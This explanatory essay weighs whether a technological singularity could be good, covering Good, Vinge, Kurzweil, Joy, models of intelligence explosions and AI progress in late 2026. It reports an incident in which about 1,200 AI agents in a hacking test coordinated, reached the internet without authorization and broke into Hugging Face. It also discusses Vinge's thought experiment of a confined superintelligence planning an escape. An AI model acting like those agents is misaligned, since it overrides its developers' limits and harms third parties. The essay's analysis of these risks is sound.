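# Whether a technological singularity can be good, and why hopeful forecasters remain uncertain

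## What a singularity is and what would count as a good one

A technological singularity is a period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change beyond what people can reliably predict. The intelligence could belong to machines or to people with enhanced brains, though most discussion now concerns artificial intelligence (AI). In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled that John von Neumann had described accelerating technology as bringing human history toward "some essential singularity." Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician, later connected the word with superhuman intelligence, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide readership in 2005.

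In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the potential benefits, and the end of the human race among the potential dangers. The novelist David Brin distinguishes a positive singularity from a negative one. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, he adds that nobody can prove either path more likely. So a person can be both hopeful and doubtful about the same event without contradiction, but how the hope and doubt fit together depends on definitions that people often leave unstated.

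### Three ideas under one name

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity" and identifies three main groups among them: an intelligence explosion, a limit on prediction, and accelerating change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the same division in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work will also surpass them at designing its successor. If nothing stopped the loop earlier, it would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*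 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the explosion by its pace, with AI speeding up AI research so much that advances which would otherwise take years arrive in months or less.

The gains from such a loop can also shrink. Suppose, as Chalmers does when he considers objections, that a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would keep rising, but it would level off about 21 percent above the starting point. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that the AI researcher François Chollet is among the critics who expect diminishing returns, or other limits on self-improvement, to prevent an explosion.

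Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation that economists commonly use for this problem. Let A stand for the capability of AI, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dA/dt = kAʳ

where k is a constant and r measures how strongly present capability feeds further growth. With r equal to 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. With r below 1, it is slower than that. With r above 1, the curve would reach infinity on a finite date, which is what "singularity" means in mathematics. Hardly anyone expects this to happen to a real quantity, because the equation would stop describing the world before the date arrived. Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without ever heading for infinity on a particular date, as it does when dA/dt = A log A. For the curve to go vertical, the time that each generation of AI needs to produce the next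 must shrink toward zero, and training a leading model can currently take three months or more. Good's explosion needs nothing so extreme, and an objection to infinite growth leaves it standing.

Vinge was concerned with whether people could foresee what would happen after superintelligence. To predict where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. By analogy, nobody of human intelligence could work out what a superintelligence would do. The strong form of this idea, that the future after superintelligence is wholly unpredictable, goes too far, because a spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still expect it to win. Transpolitica gives the example of a bomb triggered by random radioactive decay, which will clearly do terrible damage even though nobody can predict when it will go off. Similarly, people facing a singularity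 might know that the change will be enormous but be unable to foresee the particulars that would make it good or bad.

Accelerating change is the more familiar idea that advances in technology speed up further advances, so recent decades are a poor guide to how much change the next ones will bring. Its strong form adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive, which is how Kurzweil makes his forecasts. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research group Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index of AI capability rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change of pace in April 2024. This is good evidence that progress accelerated once, at roughly the time when labs turned to models that reason at length, but it does not establish that progress will keep accelerating.

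The three ideas support one another in their modest forms, but Yudkowsky points out that their strong forms contradict one another. For example, anyone who extends today's trend lines to 2099 claims to predict a world run by superhuman minds and assumes that those minds will not speed up the trend.

A person can therefore accept one idea and reject another. According to AISafety.info, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but predicts what he calls a slow takeoff, in which change builds continuously before it becomes very fast. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate until it passes a fixed human level. In that model, superhuman machines arrive and make the future hard to predict, but nothing accelerates. Ord considers a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research, which would deliver a decade of progress every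 year without a runaway loop, and he regards that as dangerous too.

### Good for whom

Chalmers distinguishes two senses in which a singularity could be good. The resulting world could be good for a given person and those they care about, or it could be good from a neutral standpoint that such a world exists. A singularity could be good in only one of these senses. If machines replaced all of humanity, the people they replaced would have good reason to object, but someone who thinks the value of lives depends on their intelligence and complexity could consider the result an improvement.

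For people now alive, a good outcome would mean benefits such as longer lives, cured diseases and higher incomes. The same outcome could be bad for humanity over the long run, since a singularity could make the present generation rich and leave its descendants under a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. A still wider standard counts every being that can suffer or flourish, including animals and, if they turn out to have experiences, machines. Brin's positive singularity, in which ordinary people are free to take part in spectacular advances but not forced to, meets a human standard but could still involve a great deal of nonhuman suffering.

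Philosophers also disagree about how to count people who do not yet exist. Those who hold a person-affecting view judge outcomes by how they affect people who already exist. On this view, extinction would be terrible because it would kill some eight billion people, but the absence of later generations would add nothing to the loss, since no one would be there to miss out. Those who hold an impersonal view count all lives, including those of people not yet born, so they also count the loss of every generation that would have followed. Both views have awkward consequences. Taken strictly, the person-affecting view gives no reason to avoid creating someone whose life would be nothing but misery. The impersonal view, at least if it simply adds lives up, can require living people to make heavy sacrifices for the sake of very many possible people.

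The worst outcomes are called existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An unending dictatorship would qualify even if everyone survived it, but a decade of mass unemployment, however painful, would not, because it would end. A forecaster's probability of existential catastrophe means little without a stated cause and time span. A ten percent chance from AI by 2100 is a very different forecast from a ten percent chance from all causes over the next thousand years.

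Much of the hope for avoiding catastrophe rests on alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its makers, or people at large, intend and value. It matters which, because a superintelligence that faithfully served its makers could help them seize power over everyone else. Chan and colleagues treat the erosion of checks on power as a separate danger from humans losing control of AI, and aligning AI with its makers would address only the loss of control.

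### Possible, likely and worth the gamble

A good singularity is possible if some realistic course of events leads to one. It is likely if the courses of events that lead to one have a high combined probability. Judging whether the gamble is worth taking requires comparing the whole spread of outcomes with what would happen otherwise. In *Singing the Singularity*, the futurist Mike Treder (2009) accused enthusiasts of calling the singularity desirable despite uncertainty they themselves admitted. One reader replied that most people were saying only that a singularity may happen and may be good. That claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to hurry.

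The usual tool for the comparison is expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Take some invented numbers. A singularity has an 80 percent chance of going well and a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. If nobody builds the machines, the remaining lives of all the people now alive are worth 1 unit, and the lives of future generations are worth 99, so refusing the gamble is worth 100. A good singularity doubles the value of present lives to 2. It leaves the 99 as it was, on the assumption that later generations would have found the same cures anyway. A good outcome is therefore worth 101 and extinction is worth 0. The expected value of the gamble is

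0.8 × 101 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.8

which falls well short of 100. The gamble is bad even though success is four times as likely as disaster.

Now keep every fact and change the values. On a person-affecting view only the lives of existing people count, so refusing is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.8 × 2, or 1.6. It has become a good bet. An impersonal view can favor the gamble too, if a good singularity would do more for the future than bring its benefits forward. Suppose that it made the lives of future generations half as valuable again, raising 99 to 148.5:

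| Lives that count | Effect of a good singularity | Value of refusing | Value of a good outcome | Expected value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present and future | Doubles the value of present lives only | 100 | 101 | 80.8 |
| Present only | Doubles the value of present lives | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Present and future | Doubles the value of present lives, raises that of future lives by half | 100 | 150.5 | 120.4 |

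At these odds, and with extinction counted as zero, the bet is worth taking only if a good outcome is worth more than 1.25 times as much as refusing. The required value is higher if the bad outcome is worse than extinction, such as a world of lasting and widespread suffering, and lower if refusing has its own dangers. For example, a 30 percent chance that humanity destroys itself without a singularity would reduce the value of refusing from 100 to 70, making the bet in the table's top row worth taking. The example also leaves out the option of waiting for better odds, which real decision-makers have.

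### What research could settle, and what it could not

Waiting helps only if people can use the time to learn or to prepare. Research would resolve some of the unknowns, such as whether a growing AI workforce would outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists who model AI research express the answer as a number, with anything above 1 implying acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields. If the number stayed in that range after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. The estimates rest on limited data, and the absence of other bottlenecks is a big assumption. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the available evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody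 outside the AI companies has the data to tell whether experiments do need that extra computing power. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider mandatory reporting, and Ord suggests that labs disclose how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next.

Other unknowns would remain until the event. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the answer depends partly on levels of capability that nobody has reached. Near the border between two kinds of growth, tiny differences lead to entirely different futures, and existing measures of intelligence are rough. Similarly, tests on weaker systems provide evidence about how a system far more capable than any yet built would behave, but the last step is an extrapolation. Chalmers observes that people are uncertain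 about values as well as facts. Even with a complete description of the world after a singularity, they would still disagree about whether it was good, and no experiment will settle whether the person-affecting or the impersonal view is right.

The speed of AI development affects how much people can learn before they need to act. If capability rises in small steps, they can study the harm each step does before taking the next. Ord warns that AI systems which improve their successors would make the jumps in capability between releases larger and remove that opportunity. Questions that research could have answered in time would then go unanswered until the answers were no longer useful.

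### AI in December 2026

The feedback loop that Good imagined is now partly running, with people still in it. AI writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, after helping to solve long-standing open problems. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November trial of six models on the group's own work tasks in which none met its standard for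 an employee, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers have also already lost control of AI agents on a small scale. In a test of hacking skills, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without authorization and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that the newest systems are probably approaching that point.

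## I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge: hope for an event that cannot be foreseen

Much of the later debate about the singularity grew out of short texts by I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge. Good wrote that human survival depended on building a superhuman machine but, by one account, later suspected that the machine would cause human extinction. Vinge hoped that people might become the superhuman minds themselves, but he doubted that anyone could see far enough ahead to bring this about, and he was troubled by what might follow even if they succeeded.

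### Good's argument and its condition

Good broke German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, where he worked under Alan Turing. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he also produced more than half the theory for using Colossus, an early electronic computer. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he suggested that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could then build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for slightly more money. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought science would then progress faster than ever before, with major advances in medicine every month. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

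Three years later, Good (1965) gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Such a machine would also be better at designing machines, he argued, and so would set off an intelligence explosion.

Good's argument for a first improvement is hard to deny. If people have built the best machine they can, and it designs machines better than they do, it should be able to improve on itself. But an explosion also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. Good's definition is also strict, since a machine that outdid every mathematician but planned experiments badly would not meet it.

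Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." This condition is circular, because people would learn to control the machine by asking it but could trust its answer only if it were already docile. Good also expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

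The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the argument usually leave out this condition. They also leave out the opening sentence of Good's paper: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat links that sentence to the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, problems that Good thought only better thinking could solve. In effect, Good assigned a very low expected value to not building the machine, so even a dangerous one could be worth building, and soon.

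### From "survival" to "extinction"

In 1998, the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award, and he submitted a short autobiography written in the third person. In a passage Barrat quotes, Good recalled writing the opening sentence of his 1965 paper during the Cold War and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought international competition would leave people unable to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

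This account depends on one unpublished document. According to Barrat, nobody read the autobiography aloud at the ceremony, and probably only Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and close friend, knew that it existed. She gave Barrat a copy after Good died in 2009. Barrat was writing a book on the dangers of AI, so he had a reason to welcome the find. The IEEE Computer Society does not mention the change of mind in its biography of Good. However, Barrat quotes Good's written words, and Pendleton had told him about the reversal before she found the text. The autobiography also repeats two sentences from the 1965 paper, and both match Virginia Tech's record of that paper. The reversal is probably genuine, but it is harder to judge how firmly Good held the new view, since he wrote only that he suspected it and gave barely a sentence of argument.

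His reason was a clear break from his earlier writing. In 1962, Good had wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would confer by satellite and decide to join together, which might even lead to world government. By 1998, he expected rivalry between countries to prevent humans from controlling the machines.

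### Why Vinge thought the event unavoidable

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, accepted Good's account of runaway machine intelligence but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that the machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman mind. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself. The first three routes depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and because of that trend Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared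 before 2005 or after 2030. Four years of that period remain, and computers have come much closer to superhuman intelligence than the other routes have.

Vinge also described how he could be wrong. At a 1992 workshop, most participants put computers that matched the brain's raw power ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If so, the hardware of the day might have been ten billion times too weak, and progress would level off, leaving people with powerful machines that never developed minds. By 1998, Vinge considered software the likelier barrier, because every attempt to build very large and complex systems might fail.

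Vinge was sure, though, that the singularity would happen if it could. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbade one would merely ensure that someone else got it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. His argument is a strong reason to expect a ban by one country to fail, but a weaker reason to expect the same of an agreement that each country can check the others are keeping, which he did not examine.

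Vinge was equally doubtful that the result could be controlled. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and using only their results. In response, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Each hour for the captors would give the prisoner the equivalent of more than a century to plan an escape. The captors would be badly outmatched, but they would keep some control, since a prisoner who can act only through a narrow data link still has to wait for them to respond.

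Another approach is to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge expected that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favor the more dangerous machine. His objection depends on the claim that safety always reduces ability, which he asserted without evidence. Experiments can now test how well developers can instill values in AI. The objection also depends on competition, since rivals who all accepted the same handicap would have no reason to drop the rules.

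### The best case, and who would enjoy it

Vinge could imagine outcomes worse than extinction. Superhuman minds might keep human-equivalent minds as components, some of which would only process signals, and the components might be the nearest thing to humanity left.

At the other extreme, he asked what people would want if they could tailor the singularity to their wishes. They would become their own successors, an idea close to Ray Kurzweil's later forecast that people would merge with machines. Their memory of their origins would temper any injustice. People who chose to stay unaltered would be treated kindly, and might even seem to be the masters of godlike slaves. Everyone could live as long as the universe could be made to last.

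Vinge found even this world unsettling. He argued that a mind that stays at the same capacity cannot live forever in any worthwhile sense, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a tape loop. To go on living, it would have to grow, and eventually it might feel no kinship with the person it used to be. The later being would include everything the original was, but so much more that the person who had hoped to live forever might not have done so. In 1998, Vinge added that he could imagine living for ten thousand years, but that to live for a billion he would have to become something much greater. He did not object to this, but said it was "not quite what it might have seemed in the past."

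Ordinary life offers a partial answer. An old woman has little in common with the four-year-old she once was, but nobody thinks that growing up killed the child. If each stage of a life remembers and cares about the one before, a person might survive a very large change made up of many small ones. Alexander Chislenko, who took part in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, advised people to drop the notion of a fixed identity and think of themselves as processes. That answer is hard to apply to Vinge's superhuman minds too, since they could copy and merge parts of themselves, and a process that splits in two and later merges with a stranger's has no single continuous history.

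The puzzle affects how much a good singularity is worth. On a person-affecting view, an endless life loses much of its value if most of it belongs to somebody else, though a few thousand extra years as oneself would still be an enormous benefit. On an impersonal view, it hardly matters who lives the good life.

Vinge also suggested that the new era might not fit the ordinary frame of good and evil, which is based on the idea of separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly. He still expected some notions of ethics to apply. In a 1996 essay, he took bacteria as a hopeful model. They compete, but they also exchange genes, so the losers often contribute to later solutions. He thought a world of superhuman minds that competed in this way need not be cruel, though it would undermine the idea of a lasting self.

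### Enhancing people instead

Two of Vinge's four routes started from human beings and a third included them, so he hoped that one of these might be safer than building a mind from nothing. He called this approach intelligence amplification. Its modest early steps were teams of people and computers in chess tournaments, software that takes guidance from its users as well as giving it, and direct links to the brain. Even a link that carried 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. He also expected amplification to be easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

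But Vinge gave up claiming that amplification was safer. Enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite," and millions of years of evolution have taught people to treat competition as deadly. A mind that engineers built from scratch might not have that history and might be more benign. It would also lack whatever kindness evolution gave people, unless its makers managed to supply it. Vinge claimed only that amplification might give people more options.

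### Can nothing be predicted?

Vinge wrote that writers of technically careful science fiction had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future," and that he had only analogies for what lay beyond it. Taken literally, an opaque wall would leave nobody with a reason to hope for a good outcome or fear a bad one.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, but Good did not. Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on a mailing list. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that if knowledge of the world after a singularity were impossible, nobody would have any reason to try to steer toward a good one. He thought some knowledge was possible because a superintelligence would have the values its creators gave it, unless they made a serious mistake. Forecasters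 could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold and ask what each would lead to. The exception is a large one, because much of the fear about superintelligence is that its creators will make such a mistake.

Vinge compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people can, and already understand a good deal about how minds different from their own might work. In the open debate, Hal Finney answered that a butterfly understands nothing of human life but copes with the part of human behavior that matters most to it by avoiding large animals. People might foresee equally simple things about superhuman minds by reasoning from natural selection, which favors whatever survives and multiplies.

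Hanson argued on economic grounds that smarter or faster minds would make some kinds of work cheaper, which would raise output once but not necessarily make growth permanently faster. The philosopher Max More added that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and institutions, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity." The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed to the laws of nature. For example, signals almost certainly cannot travel faster than light, and no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Physicists proved the second limit only in 1982, from principles known since the 1920s, so people can discover limits on future machines without knowing how those machines will work.

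These replies refute the claim that nothing can be predicted, but they are much less useful for judging whether the outcome would be good. The speed of light would limit a cruel civilization as much as a kind one, so knowing that limit doesn't help predict which would emerge. Nielsen more or less conceded this when he said he was unsure how much anyone could predict about social and political institutions. Selection gives some cause for worry, because the minds that spread best need not be the ones that treat others well. More's point about economics is the most directly reassuring. If superhuman minds had to work at the pace of existing institutions for years, people would have time to notice and correct mistakes. But that holds only while the machines depend on people, and Vinge expected them to have their own infrastructure soon.

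Vinge softened his position, saying his central claim was that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but increasingly found a more familiar picture plausible, in which the conscious part of such a mind is not much deeper than a person's and draws on extraordinarily good intuition. In *Singularity*, a post to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally.

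### Setting the initial conditions

Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the singularity, but that people could still influence how it turned out. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that people had "the freedom to establish initial conditions" that would lead to less hostile outcomes. Research on intelligence amplification was one such condition.

Vinge also worried about the speed of the change. He had argued that no government could stop the transition to superhuman intelligence. He expected it to be extremely fast but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. He feared an arms race above all. Two countries, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good, might spy on each other and take growing risks until the race came down to its final hours. He called that a possible "real extinction event."

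Those two positions are hard to reconcile. If competition defeats any ban, it should also defeat any safety measure that puts its adopters at a disadvantage. Profitable measures would be the most likely to last, and some of Vinge's proposals met that test, since better links between people and computers already made money. He offered no comparable way to slow an arms race. He also admitted that it might not be clear which way to push, as with an avalanche.

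## Ray Kurzweil: optimism about technologies that can both help and harm

Ray Kurzweil is much surer than Vinge about which direction to push technological development, and he has given dates for its stages. He developed a machine that read printed text aloud for blind people, and later worked on language technology at Google. In *The Singularity is Near* (2005), he defined the singularity as a period of technological change so fast and deep that it would transform human life irreversibly. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he uses the word more narrowly, for the point at which people merge with AI and multiply their mental powers, which he expects around 2045. He thinks life on Earth will be profoundly better if people manage the dangers, but if they fail, "our very survival is in question."

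### From cheaper computing to merged minds

Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so the computing that a dollar buys grows exponentially. His graph starts in 1939 and covers several kinds of hardware, from electrical relays to modern chips. The points lie close to a straight line on a scale where each step up means ten times as much computing per dollar. Kurzweil infers that the trend does not depend on any one device and will outlast the transistor.

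By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the second book as it did in 2005, after inflation. That means computing per dollar doubled about every 16 months. At that pace, it would rise roughly another 90,000-fold between 2023 and 2045.

The curve shows only the falling price of computing, but Kurzweil's singularity requires much more. He expects AI to match people in every intellectual field by 2029. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports from an October 2025 lecture that he then expects molecule-sized robots to enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to the cloud. By 2045, he expects human intelligence to have grown a millionfold. The price trend can't be used to predict when such robots will work safely inside a brain.

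Unlike Good, Kurzweil does not expect an intelligence explosion. In an October 2024 interview, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent talks, he said that growth would stay exponential. In Ord's equation, this is the case where r equals 1. Kurzweil also likes to say that the world has reached the "knee of the curve," where slow growth turns steep, but an exponential curve has no such point. Where the bend appears depends on the graph's scale.

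The benefits Kurzweil forecasts would go largely to people alive today. By about 2032, he expects people to reach "longevity escape velocity," the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to their life expectancy for each year they live. People could still die in accidents, but aging would no longer make death inevitable. He also expects AI to make goods cheaper as information accounts for more of their value, and solar power to become the dominant energy source within a decade.

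### Where critics say the extrapolation breaks

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that faster chips are not necessarily smarter, in remarks reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* similarly notes that the forecast requires a far better understanding of intelligence. This objection is weaker now because developers built today's AI largely by training networks on more data with more computing power, and they still understand little of how those networks produce their answers.

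The computer scientist Jaron Lanier doubted that computers could match the brain. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that computers had already emulated clusters of neurons in detail, and he asked where Lanier would draw the line. His reply is a fair answer to the claim that computers can never match the brain, but it doesn't help predict when they might.

Kurzweil's forecast for aging is much shakier. In the March 2025 talk in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that people who look after their health already gain as much as four months of life expectancy for each year they live. He also said that life expectancy has risen from 40 in 1900 to almost 80 now, which works out at just under four months a year. To add a full year every year, medicine would have to triple its average pace of the past century within seven years. Much of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood,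 but the next would have to come from keeping old people alive longer. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports that most work on the biology of aging is still limited to cells, animals or preliminary human studies. Kurzweil expects simulated trials to replace slow human ones, but researchers would first have to check the simulations against real people, which would itself be slow because people take years to age.

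### The forecasts and the record

Kurzweil told Fortune (2017) that 86 percent of the 147 predictions he had made for 2009 were correct. That figure comes from his own analysis, and he is a lenient judge. For example, he said his forecast that self-driving cars would arrive by 2009 was "not completely wrong" because experimental ones existed.

| Forecast | Kurzweil's date | Position in late 2026 |
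|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 2009 | Missed, though they were in use by 2025 |
| AI passes the Turing test by conversing indistinguishably from a person | 2029 | Passed in looser forms, unsettled under his own rules |
| AI matches people in every intellectual field | 2029 | Ahead of people in some fields, behind in others |
| Longevity escape velocity | About 2032 | Treatments mostly at an early stage |
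| Molecular robots link brains to the cloud | 2030s | Surgical implants let some paralyzed patients control computers |
| People merge with AI and gain a millionfold in intelligence | 2045 | Far off |

Kurzweil's forecasts about AI have held up best. In 1999, he first named 2029 as the date for human-level AI. By his account of a Stanford conference the following year, most experts then thought it was about a century away. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* (2023) that the leading systems already passed the test. Kurzweil does not count it as passed on that basis, because his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor has much harder rules. In an interview quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he expected AI in 2026 to resemble human-level intelligence without convincing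 everyone. That describes the present well, since AI has solved famous mathematical problems but fails Epoch AI's test for an employee.

According to Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both said this year that the singularity had begun, sooner than Kurzweil predicted. They mean that AI is driving change faster than people can keep up, which is closer to Vinge's idea. Kurzweil means the merger of humans with AI, which has barely started.

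Kurzweil's forecasts that depend on computers are coming true sooner than those that depend on human bodies. This is awkward for him because, on his own timetable, people will live alongside superhuman AI for more than a decade before they have fully merged with it, and delays in brain technology would lengthen that period. He also has a stake in the merger as an adviser to Subsense, a brain-computer interface company, according to Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). In that article, he describes AI as something people made to expand who they are, while the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that people who enhance their brains too far may end their own lives without knowing it. Her warning is a version of Vinge's worry about identity.

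### What could go wrong

When an interviewer asked Kurzweil in March 2025 why superintelligence would not turn hostile, he said, "I am not totally optimistic," and pointed to superpowers that want to control people. Kurzweil (2024) explains his doubts more fully in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an essay adapted from the second book. A drone that carries medicine to a hospital cut off by rain could later carry a bomb to the same hospital. An AI that could stop a nuclear attack could also help to launch one. The helpful and harmful uses depend on the same ability, so nobody can remove the danger by building only the helpful kind.

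Kurzweil doubts that people would want their country to observe a ban on autonomous weapons if an enemy ignored it. Military powers also have strong reasons to race for superintelligence, because it could decide wars and bring enormous economic gains. A country that rushes to build it may neglect alignment.

He also thinks people will be unable to understand most of a superintelligence's decisions, even with an explanation. The best Go player in the world would not entirely follow an explanation of the moves made by a program far better than any human. Mathematicians are already in something like this position. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that understanding them may take months or even years. People and computers can at least check a proof line by line before they understand why it works, whereas an AI's advice on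 whether to retaliate against a missile launch would come with no proof to check.

Kurzweil puts some hope in "eliciting latent knowledge," research on getting an AI to report everything relevant that it knows instead of what it thinks people want to hear. But he gives no probability of catastrophe in the essay, so readers cannot use it to judge whether the risk is worth taking.

### Three grounds for cautious optimism

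Kurzweil nevertheless recommends cautious optimism. He argues that markets reward useful AI, that AI grows out of human society and so will reflect human values, and that humanity has already shown with nuclear weapons that it can restrain itself.

The market argument is that companies build AI to solve real problems, and each step toward superintelligence has to win customers. Developers therefore have a strong reason to fix faults that customers notice. Kurzweil's favorite example is that AI systems now invent false statements less often. But customers can't press developers to fix faults they never see, and a perfectly accurate system can still pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Buyers may also want products that hurt other people. Armies are customers too, so market demand is partly responsible for the arms race that worries Kurzweil.

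In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) objected that nobody would trust an open market with nuclear weapons. He thought AI was even more dangerous and wanted governments to regulate it under collectively agreed rules.

Kurzweil argues that AI will reflect human values because, in an important sense, it will be us. Hibbard asked, "But which of us?" The rich and powerful would get enhanced minds first. Without regulation, he expected gaps in intelligence between people to grow wider than the gap between people and their pets, while the people at the top kept all their competitive instincts. AI could therefore reflect human values and still produce a cruel society. Kurzweil's argument is also weakest for the period when he most needs it, after AI surpasses people but before they merge with it. The argument would then depend on AI absorbing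 human values from its training and surroundings, an assumption Eliezer Yudkowsky came to doubt.

Kurzweil's nuclear argument comes from his childhood, when most people around him thought nuclear war was almost inevitable. He credits human wisdom for the fact that it never came. But survival is poor evidence of how large the risk was, because if the worst had happened, the people it killed could not have reported it.

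Suppose that 100 planets build nuclear weapons, and each then faces a 2 percent chance every year of a war that kills everyone on it. After 80 years, about 20 still have inhabitants. On another 100 planets, the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, and about 92 survive. Historians on every surviving planet look back on 80 years without such a war, and those on the 20 riskier planets may well credit their ancestors' wisdom for what was luck. An outsider who picked one planet in advance and saw it survive would have moderate evidence that it was one of the safer ones, since survival is between four and five times as likely there. The inhabitants could not have observed their own extinction, so philosophers disagree about how much they should discount their survival as evidence.

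This problem applies only to wars that leave no survivors. Plenty of people would have survived a war that destroyed ten cities, so the lack of one since 1945 is evidence of restraint. Disarmament is too. According to a Cato Institute review of Kurzweil's second book, the number of active warheads has fallen from 64,449 in 1986 to about 9,440 now. But the restraint came from governments that tightly controlled these weapons and negotiated over them, so it supports regulation more than markets. And unlike a warhead, which does nothing until somebody fires it, AI is in constant, profitable use and can act on its own.

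### Bill Joy's case for giving up research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, foresaw the same future as Kurzweil but drew the opposite lesson from it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to meeting Kurzweil at a conference in 1998. He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species. He called for "relinquishment," or giving up research on technologies that can copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying machine or germ could turn a single mistake into a worldwide disaster.

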